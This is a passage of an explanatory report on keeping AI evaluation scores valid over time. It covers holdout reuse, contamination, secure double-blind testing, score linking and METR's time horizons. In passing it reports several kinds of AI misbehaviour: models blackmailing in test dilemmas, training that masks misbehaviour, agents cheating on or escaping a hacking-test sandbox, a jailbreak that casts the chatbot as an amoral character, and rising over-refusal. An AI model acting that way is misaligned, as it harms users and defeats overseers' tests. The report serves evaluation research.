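These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. Real variants share most of their training and tend to fail the same items, so the excess would be smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it would fall from 3.7 points to about 2.6. If the company retests the winner on 300 new items, the winner's expected score goes back to 90%.

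### What a developer can learn from scores alone

In that example, the company had all 50 variants before it tested any of them. More often, a developer looks at a score, changes the model and tests again, so each new version depends on what the developer learned about the test from earlier scores. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse of a held-out set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to reuse held-out data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, and held out half of the examples. They then built a classifier from 500 features that happened to correlate with the label in both halves. No classifier can predict random labels more than 50% of the time on average, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out half.

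Their remedy, the *reusable holdout*, puts a program between the developer and the held-out data. Applied to a safety suite with practice items and hidden items, it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program computes its pass rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates are close, the program returns the practice score. The developer learns only that the hidden score is similar.
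3. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out the hidden score by probing for the exact cut-off. With high probability, every answer is close to the true pass rate until the budget runs out, however the developer chooses what to submit. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with this method, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true 50%.

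The guarantee requires very many hidden items. Suppose a developer wants 100 answers, all within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and a budget of 10. The formula in the proof requires about 55 million hidden items. If the developer had fixed all 100 models in advance, about 1,700 would be enough. Dwork and colleagues don't intend people to use the proof's settings directly, and looser ones worked in their experiment with 10,000 held-out examples. But a team with 300 hidden prompts would probably have to add so much noise that it couldn't detect a difference of two or three points.

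*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler method for competitions, which releases a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of 2 points, a developer whose best score is 90% sees 90% again if the next variant gets 91.3%. If a later variant gets 92.3%, the developer sees 92%, because the method also rounds the score.

Someone can manipulate an ordinary leaderboard that reports every score precisely by submitting many guesses and combining the ones that score well. The error this can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 makes it ten times larger. Over the same increase, the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error grows by only about a quarter. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard,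 so participants would have lost little by switching to it.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far. A developer that submits a worse model sees its old score again, so the Ladder can't reveal a regression or show whether a particular model is fit for release. A lucky variant can still clear the margin, so the Ladder also can't remove the luck from the example with 50 variants. Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

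Both methods limit what scores reveal, but neither keeps the prompts secret. In the competitions that Blum and Hardt had in mind, participants could see the test questions as long as the answers stayed secret. A safety team can't rely on secret answers, because a developer that sees a harmful prompt already knows to train the model to refuse it.

### How much do developers overfit in practice?

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for overfitting in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They built a new version of each by repeating the original process as closely as they could, then tested old and new models on both versions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new version of CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new version of ImageNet.

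The drop could have come from overfitting, harder new images or chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about a point. To distinguish overfitting from harder images, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have made them drop further. Instead, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking hardly changed on either test, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

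Even that may have been partly an artefact of how they chose the new images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) corrected for statistical bias in the replication and explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet. So if the invented company's model scores 96% on the old hard tier and 88% on a new one, the team should run older models on both tiers and check whether their scores drop by a similar amount before concluding that the model has overfitted.

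*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety filters did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. This suggests contamination, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

Blum and Hardt offer a reason why reusing a test sometimes does little damage. Researchers who use it only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. But developers with more at stake may use a test more aggressively.

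Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. They found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

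They also measured the effect of training on examples similar to the test prompts. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from none to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

The closest evidence for safety suites comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. The researchers generated thousands of new scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the bad action. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more data.

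Despite this apparent progress, the model did not improve on separate automated audits of its behaviour. Hiding the test items wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the training scenarios didn't have to copy them. The researchers warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit. So a developer can improve its test scores, but it needs evidence that the improvement carries over to tests its training did not resemble. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one way around a model's refusals.

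### What each defence can do

| Defence | Test items in training data | Training on similar examples | Choosing variants by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden items | Prevents it while they stay hidden | No effect | No effect if the developer sees scores |
| Canary strings | Help developers remove copies | No effect | No effect |
| Limits on submissions | No effect | No effect | Reduce the advantage |
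| Rotation | Replaces leaked items | Little effect if new items follow the old pattern | Removes past luck from new scores |
| Fresh generation | Avoids it unless items recur | Little effect if the generator has a pattern | Removes past luck from new scores |
| Publishing public and hidden scores | Exposes memorised public items | No effect if both sets are alike | Exposes selection on public items |

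A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on at least one of those files. The method only works if developers do the search, and it fails when somebody copies the test items without the string.

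Hiding the test items is the strongest defence against contamination, though the study of 60 benchmarks included too few private benchmarks to show whether those stay useful longer. Angulo and colleagues list five kinds of contamination and argue that hiding the items prevents only one. For example, a model may still have trained on the published report that an expert used to write a secret question. An AI agent can also find the answers during the test, on the web or in files that the testers left behind. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems, though accounts differ on whether they got the answers that way.

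To limit how much companies gain by reporting only their best variant, Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every submitted variant's score and allow each company perhaps three private variants at a time. On a 300-item test where each variant's true pass rate is 90%, choosing the best of three inflates the score by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 27. But a company could test three more variants the next week, so publishing every score is the more important rule.

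New test items can repeat earlier ones. Chatbot Arena's users write prompts every day, but 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Generated items can also share a pattern that models learn. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues suggest that testers choose some harmless changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and report scores with and without them. This would detect whether a model had learned superficial features of the prompts. It probably wouldn't have detected the problem at Anthropic, which required a different kind of test.

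### AILuminate

AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark run by the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons, combines several of these defences. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and bad financial advice, and grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a practice set and a hidden official set. Each now has 12,000 prompts per language. Anyone can download a demonstration set with a tenth of the practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes three ways to run the test:

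| Version | Prompts | Judge | Use of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline practice | Practice set | Open-source | Adjusting the model |
| Online practice | Random half of the full benchmark set | Private | Internal only |
| Official | Complete hidden set | Private | Formal grade |

Developers can therefore prepare without seeing the official prompts, and a model that has only memorised the practice set should do worse on the official one. But developers also learn from the practice prompts what AILuminate's prompts are like, so a good official grade shows only that a system handles this kind of prompt well. It may do worse on long conversations or disguised requests.

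If the random half comes from the hidden prompts, the online practice test could also help a developer choose a variant that scores well by chance. This effect is small because the set is large. With 6,000 prompts and a true pass rate of 90%, the best of 50 variants would score about 0.9 points too high on the practice test. On the official test, where the other half of the prompts would be new, it would score about 0.4 points too high. The error would be larger for a single hazard, which has far fewer prompts.

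A published gap between practice and official scores would help detect overfitting, as long as MLCommons split the prompts at random and used the same judge for both sets. With 12,000 prompts in each set and pass rates around 90%, a gap of more than 0.8 points would be hard to explain by chance. A team with 300 prompts in each set would need a gap of almost 5 points.

MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into its AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when their statistics deteriorate, for example when they stop separating models, rather than on a fixed schedule. It would then check that the set still covers all 12 hazards and a suitable range of difficulty. In 2026 it was still building the first parts of this rotation system. BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median of 26 benchmarks was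 5. That score is a judgement of the benchmark's design, not a record of how long it has lasted, and MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade without maintenance.

### Testing a model without showing its developer the prompts

Prompts are hard to keep hidden because testers usually have to send them to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes tests used to require either giving the developer the prompts or giving the testers the model.

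In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried a third option with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had processed. They used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner shouldn't be able to read it. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint, uploads its secret material and approves the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the agreed results. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, handled the encrypted prompts and scored the responses.

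The prompts were much better protected than on an ordinary commercial service, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The pilot also used a small model that fits on one chip, while the largest models would need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the computing cost.

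An enclave protects the prompts, but it doesn't limit how much a developer learns from scores. If Google could run 50 variants of a model through the enclave and see every score, it could still pick the one that scored best by chance.

### The case against secret tests

Secrecy also hides a suite's mistakes. Outsiders could question OR-Bench's street-art prompt because Cui and colleagues had published it. If a hidden suite counts a reasonable answer as a failure, the developer may never find out why its model lost points, and other researchers can't rerun the test to check the score. A developer also can't fix a real weakness if it learns only that its model failed 4% of the prompts on self-harm.

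When the prompts are hidden, everyone has to trust the organisation that runs the test. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which all make AI models, co-wrote the AILuminate paper. Their involvement brought in useful expertise, but it also gives outsiders a reason to ask who can see the prompts. Trask and colleagues report that AILuminate's suppliers worked under strict confidentiality rules and that MLCommons didn't share the prompts broadly within its working groups.

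One way to protect a suite is to have a trusted third party, such as a government body, hold the items. For example, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment. Neither the developer nor a competitor then controls the test, although not everyone can check the result.

MLCommons argues that the methods should be open even when the prompts are private. It plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, so that auditors can examine its decisions. Published scores should also come with more information about possible leaks. Angulo and colleagues looked at 41 evaluation documents and found none that dealt with all five kinds of contamination they define. The people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the detailed counts are rough. Angulo and colleagues also propose a reporting form that lets testers write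 "unknown" when they don't know the answer.

Designers can also publish retired items, along with the models' responses and the judge's decisions. Outsiders can then find bad labels and recalculate old scores, though perhaps only after people have stopped using those models. But publishing the items gives developers more examples to train on, so it is safest when the replacements differ from the retired items in more than wording.

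Retired items aren't a fair sample of those still in use. If a team retires items because they are faulty or have become too easy, outsiders will see mostly the worst ones. To judge the current test, an independent expert could read a random sample of the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. If the expert reads 200 and finds no wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the whole set is probably below 1.5%.

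## How can scores be compared after the suite has changed?

Suppose the invented company replaces all but a few of its harmful prompts in January because some have leaked and others have become too easy. Its June model had refused 137 of the 150 old prompts, and its next model refuses 120 of the 150 new ones. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the next model is less safe or the new prompts are harder.

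Exam boards have the same problem every year, since they can't reuse last year's paper. They solve it by *linking*, or converting scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. Kolen and Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*, the standard text, reserves the stricter term "equating" for versions with similar content and difficulty, whose scores can be used interchangeably. A safety team that makes its suite harder on purpose can't expect interchangeable scores and has to accept a rougher conversion.

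### Anchor items and shared test-takers

Evaluators can link two versions of a suite by keeping some *anchor items* unchanged in both, or by giving both versions to the same test-takers. The second method is awkward with people, who get tired and learn from the first test. A language model with fixed weights does neither if it starts each conversation afresh, so AI evaluators can easily use this method even though exam boards often can't.

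Suppose the company keeps 20 harmful prompts as anchors and calibrates each version with item response theory, using the models available at the time. Each calibration sets zero at the average ability of its own models, so if newer models are safer, zero on the new scale means a safer model than zero on the old one. The conversion is

θ_old = Aθ_new + B

Here *A* corrects for the difference in unit size between the two scales, and *B* corrects for the difference in their zero points. Item difficulties convert in the same way, so we can calculate both numbers from the anchors. In the simplest method, *A* is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. *B* is then their mean difficulty on the old scale minus *A* times their mean difficulty on the new one.

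If the anchors' difficulties have the same spread on both scales, *A* is 1. Suppose their mean is 0.5 on the old scale and −0.3 on the new one. Then *B* is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, and a model with an ability of 0.4 on the new scale has an ability of 1.2 on the old one. The anchors look easier on the new scale only because the company compared them with safer models.

Kolen and Brennan advise making the anchors a miniature version of the whole test. As a rule of thumb, they recommend that anchors make up at least a fifth of the test, although about 30 may be enough for a very long one. A fifth of 150 harmful prompts is 30 anchors, so 20 is on the low side. The harmless prompts need their own anchors and conversion.

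### When an anchor's difficulty drifts

This assumes that the anchors are as hard as they used to be. Suppose five of the 20 have leaked into training data and are now two units easier for new models. That lowers the anchors' mean on the new scale by 5 × 2/20 = 0.5, to −0.8, so *B* becomes 1.3. The company then overrates every new model by 0.5. If a model really passes an item with a discrimination of 2 half the time, its converted ability would predict a pass 73% of the time.

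Specialists in testing call a change like this *item parameter drift*. Leaks can cause it, but so can developers training on similar prompts, or a company changing its policy so that models treat a request differently. Drift can also make items harder. Järviniemi and colleagues found evidence that newer models are more sensitive to conflicts between goals, which suggests that anchors built on such conflicts could become harder.

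To look for drift, the team can subtract each anchor's new difficulty from its old one. In the example, 15 anchors differ by about 0.8 and five by about 2.8. If the team drops those five and recalculates, *B* returns to 0.8. The team should set the rule for dropping anchors beforehand, or it will be tempted to drop the ones that make its newest model look bad.

The smallest drift this can detect depends on the number of models. With 30 models in each calibration, the difficulty estimate for an item of average difficulty and a discrimination of 2 has a standard error of roughly 0.24 on each scale, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.33. A two-unit shift in one anchor would stand out, but a half-unit shift would be hard to distinguish from chance.

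The comparison also can't detect drift that all the anchors share. If all 20 had leaked, they would all differ by about 2.8, so none would stand out, and the company would conclude that models had become much safer.

The team can use shared test-takers to check the anchor-based estimate of *B* independently, by running several old models on the new prompts and leaving out the anchors. If those models average 0 on the old scale and −0.8 on the new one, *B* is 0.8. An estimate of 1.3 from the anchors would then be suspicious, because the old models finished training before the leak, so it can't have affected their scores.

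### Judges, settings and retired models

A changed judge can alter scores even when the items and responses stay the same. FAR.AI's method of judging missed 23.6% of real breaks and raised false alarms on 2.3% of safe responses. Suppose a better judge misses 10% and raises false alarms on 1%:

| True break rate | Old judge reports | New judge reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 27.7% |

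The new judge makes the safer model look safer and the weaker model look weaker, so the team can't correct for the change by adding or subtracting a constant. But if it saved the full responses, it can have the new judge score them and restore the comparison without rerunning the tested models. A team that kept only passes and failures can't do this, and it may not be able to go back to the old judge either if that was a commercial model its developer has since withdrawn.

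Other changes alter the responses themselves. A model may do worse because the prompt format has changed or because it has lost access to a tool. Allowing more attempts or computation can also change what a score means. The eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same sampling settings throughout, but it capped every response at 1,024 tokens. If a later team allowed longer responses, it couldn't assume that its results were on the same scale.

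In all these cases, the clean solution is to run the same models under the old and new conditions. The team can't do this with a model that is no longer available because its developer has retired it. The team can store the files of open-weight models and use them as permanent references, but the strongest models are often available only through their developers' services.

### A scale measured in human time

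METR has had to deal with most of these problems in its time-horizon series, which measures capability, not safety. The series doesn't depend on anchors in the usual way, because its unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, comes from outside the test. A two-hour task therefore has the same place on the scale in every version of the suite.

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

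log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and *α* and *β* are the numbers that fit its results best. The model's *time horizon* is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, or 2^(*α*/*β*). If *β* is 0.6 and the horizon is 128 minutes, the curve predicts success on 65% of 64-minute tasks and 35% of 256-minute tasks. The horizon for 80% success would be about 26 minutes.

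According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on every task. Language models and keyword searches help flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs.

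A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours also refer to how long the task takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

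Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time people take to do a task predicts its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed data on 26 models and 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty changed little between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

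### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR published its first suite in March 2025 and replaced it in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new version has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The other 102 original tasks are unchanged, so nearly half the new suite could serve as anchors. METR also doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and moved to different evaluation software.

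It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Model | First suite, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

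The weakest models' estimates fell and the others rose, so the revision stretched the scale. From the older GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first suite and 6.5 times on the second. In linking terms, *A* was about 1.13 for these two models, but it would have stayed at 1 with a perfect external unit. Both GPT-4 estimates also lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, so a small change in success could have changed them substantially.

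Progress looked faster with METR's new suite. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days with either suite, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the new suite would have changed them.

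METR tested the new software separately. On the first suite's tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR also ran o3 on both suites with both kinds of software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

| o3's horizon, minutes | Old software | New software |
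| --- | --- | --- |
| First suite | 94 | 78 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's estimate whichever software METR used. Changing the software affected the estimate on the first suite but hardly at all on the second, and METR concludes that the software accounts for a fairly small share of the overall changes. A safety team that changes its judge and its prompts in the same month could separate the two effects in the same way, by testing every combination of old and new judge and prompts.

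Before OpenAI withdrew an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, METR ran both on the new tasks with the old software. Some other models were already unavailable.

### When few tasks are long enough

A suite has an upper limit even when its scores are reported on a time scale that has none. By February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

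The interval is so wide because only a few tasks can separate a very strong model from an even stronger one. Suppose a suite has ten 16-hour tasks and *β* is again 0.6. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about five of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon about eight. A model that completes seven could easily be either, since the weaker model would complete seven or more 17% of the time and the stronger one would complete seven or fewer about 42% of the time. Hundreds of shorter tasks help less than one might expect, because the two models should pass 92% and 97% of one-hour tasks, and a few faulty tasks could hide that difference.

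METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Analysis choices also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it kept its curves from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so anyone who compared a corrected figure with an uncorrected one would have misjudged the progress between the two models.

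The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR lacked valid measurements. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

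The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because if every human time is 50% too long, every horizon is also 50% too long and the growth rate stays the same. That only holds if the error is the same across all tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the trend.

METR moved to new, harder tasks in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The models are clearly much more capable than those of a year earlier, but it is harder to compare their results exactly with those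 on the previous suite, because most human times in the new suite are estimates. If the estimates were 50% too long, a 40-hour task would really take about 27 hours, an error equal to about two months of progress at the current pace.

A shared unit also doesn't make different kinds of work comparable. The new suite includes open-ended tasks that people have to judge, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use. Faisal reports that none of the models' designs was good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on that task. A model can therefore have a long horizon on checkable tasks and still be a poor judge of what to test.

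### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes the opposite approach with its Capabilities Index, which has no outside unit. The index combines 41 benchmarks by comparing models that have been tested on several of them, much as two exams can be compared using students who sat both. If one model scores 90% on benchmark X and 40% on benchmark Y, Y is probably harder. A newer model tested only on Y can still be placed on the common scale.

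*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats an item and predicts a model's score as

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Old benchmarks can stay in the calculation after the best models have saturated them, because they still help to place weaker models and harder benchmarks. Epoch AI also uses Bayesian modelling to show the uncertainty.

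Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the index's units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI's rough plan is to keep those values as it adds benchmarks. The two values determine *A* and *B*, so every other score depends on the raw capability estimates for those two models. Suppose these estimates are 1.0 and 2.0, so that a newer model at 3.0 gets an index of 170. If added benchmarks move GPT-5's estimate to 2.2 and leave the other two unchanged, the newer model's index drops to about 163 even though the model hasn't changed.

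According to Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch AI's method can combine very different benchmarks because it doesn't need human completion times for each, but its index is harder to interpret than a number of hours. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. So even for capability, a single scale can rank two models wrongly for a particular purpose.

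The method also needs plenty of overlap. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of third-party notes, Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Can a safety suite be linked?

Nobody appears to have published a tested conversion between two versions of a safety suite, or a series like METR's for one. OpenAI came close to providing the data for a conversion when it reported eight models' scores on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. But scores on the older test had already levelled off, so converting back to the old scale would give nearly every model the same score. To build a useful conversion, teams have to test the same models on both versions before scores on the old one level off.

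Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete responses from 169 models on eight safety benchmarks, far more overlap than most exam boards could arrange. But those benchmarks don't measure a single ability. Converting scores would be imprecise even between the two refusal benchmarks with a correlation of 0.89, because predicting a model's ability on one from its ability on the other leaves a typical error of almost half a standard deviation. Converting refusal strictness into truthfulness would be meaningless, because the two are almost uncorrelated.

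Propensity scores are harder to link across versions of a suite than capability scores. People rarely disagree about whether a program works, but a company can decide that its model should now translate hateful text that it used to refuse. Once the response that earns credit changes, the item can't serve as an anchor, even if its wording is identical. The old and new scores may also measure different tendencies if the new version encourages the behaviour in a different way, for example with a harmless-sounding tool name where the old items used a conflict between goals. And where a model can be too cautious as well as too reckless, a higher score isn't always better.

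It would help to check whether different groups of test-takers produce the same conversion, as Kolen and Brennan describe. A safety team could estimate *B* separately from small open-weight models and from leading commercial ones. If it gets 0.8 and 0.7, one conversion probably works for both. If it gets 0.8 and −0.2, the new items are harder for one kind of model in a way that the old ones weren't, and the team shouldn't publish a converted score.

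So linking looks feasible for something narrow, such as refusing plainly harmful requests in single messages under a fixed policy, but much less promising for "safety" as a whole. Safeguard tests come closest to having an outside unit like METR's, because the hours attackers spend are a meaningful measure whatever items a suite contains. But tools improve each year, so an expert can build a stronger attack in the same time. Evaluators would therefore have to rerun old systems with new attackers to keep the scale steady.

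### A procedure for changing versions

1. Overlap the versions. Run both on the same weak and strong models, and choose anchors from every important kind of item, with separate sets for harmful and harmless requests.
2. Keep the anchors secret. Don't publish them as examples, and run them on outside services only when a comparison needs them. A few unused reserves can replace any that leak.
3. Rerun old models before their developers retire them. Save the full responses, settings and dates, and store some open-weight models as permanent references.
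4. Change the judge or software separately from the items, or test the combinations as METR did with o3.
5. Check the anchors for drift, and compare the conversion they give with the one from shared models.
6. Publish both scores during the overlap, with the converted score labelled as an estimate and its uncertainty beside it.

The invented company would therefore run the June model on the January prompts. If that model refuses 112 of the 150, its successor's 120 on the same prompts may be a small improvement rather than a fall from 137, although a difference of eight prompts could be chance.

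Errors build up when a suite changes often. If each conversion has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of nine has a standard error of 0.3. Errors from leaks add up faster if they all favour newer models. A team can limit this buildup by running some stored models on both the first and latest versions of the suite and linking those two versions directly.

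## Do results still hold when the deployed model changes?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the model behind GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the new model's bad behaviour, and on 28 April it started putting the old model back. Both models were called GPT-4o. A team that tested GPT-4o on 20 April would have had an accurate score for a model that ChatGPT's users were no longer getting on the 25th.

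Scores can go out of date even if the suite never changes, because the deployed model can change. Developers don't always announce these changes, so evaluators may have to detect them and work out whether they affect safety.

### What can change under one name

| What changes | Example | Does requesting a dated model version keep it fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer trains the model further on user feedback | Yes, until the developer withdraws that version |
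| System prompt | The company tells its chatbot to flatter users less | Not in the chatbot, but testers who use the developer interface can usually write their own |
| Filters | A classifier starts to block more questions about viruses | No |
| Routing | Sensitive conversations go to a different model | No |
| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights so that the model runs more cheaply | Not necessarily |
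| Serving software | The provider switches to a faster program for running the model | Not necessarily |

Rounding a model's weights can change whether it refuses a request. A model writes its response one token at a time, so if refusing and complying are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change the first word and with it the rest of the response. Several companies may also host the same open-weight model with different settings, so two testers who request it by name from a marketplace may not get the same system.

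### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot isn't supposed to answer directly and labelled the responses by hand. They then repeated the questions inside a popular jailbreak that asks the chatbot to play an amoral character.

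| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| With the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's drop from 21 answers to 5 is too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 could be. GPT-4 also became more reluctant in general, answering 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June. Whether that counts as over-refusal depends on whether a chatbot should offer opinions, but a suite containing only harmful requests wouldn't have shown this change.

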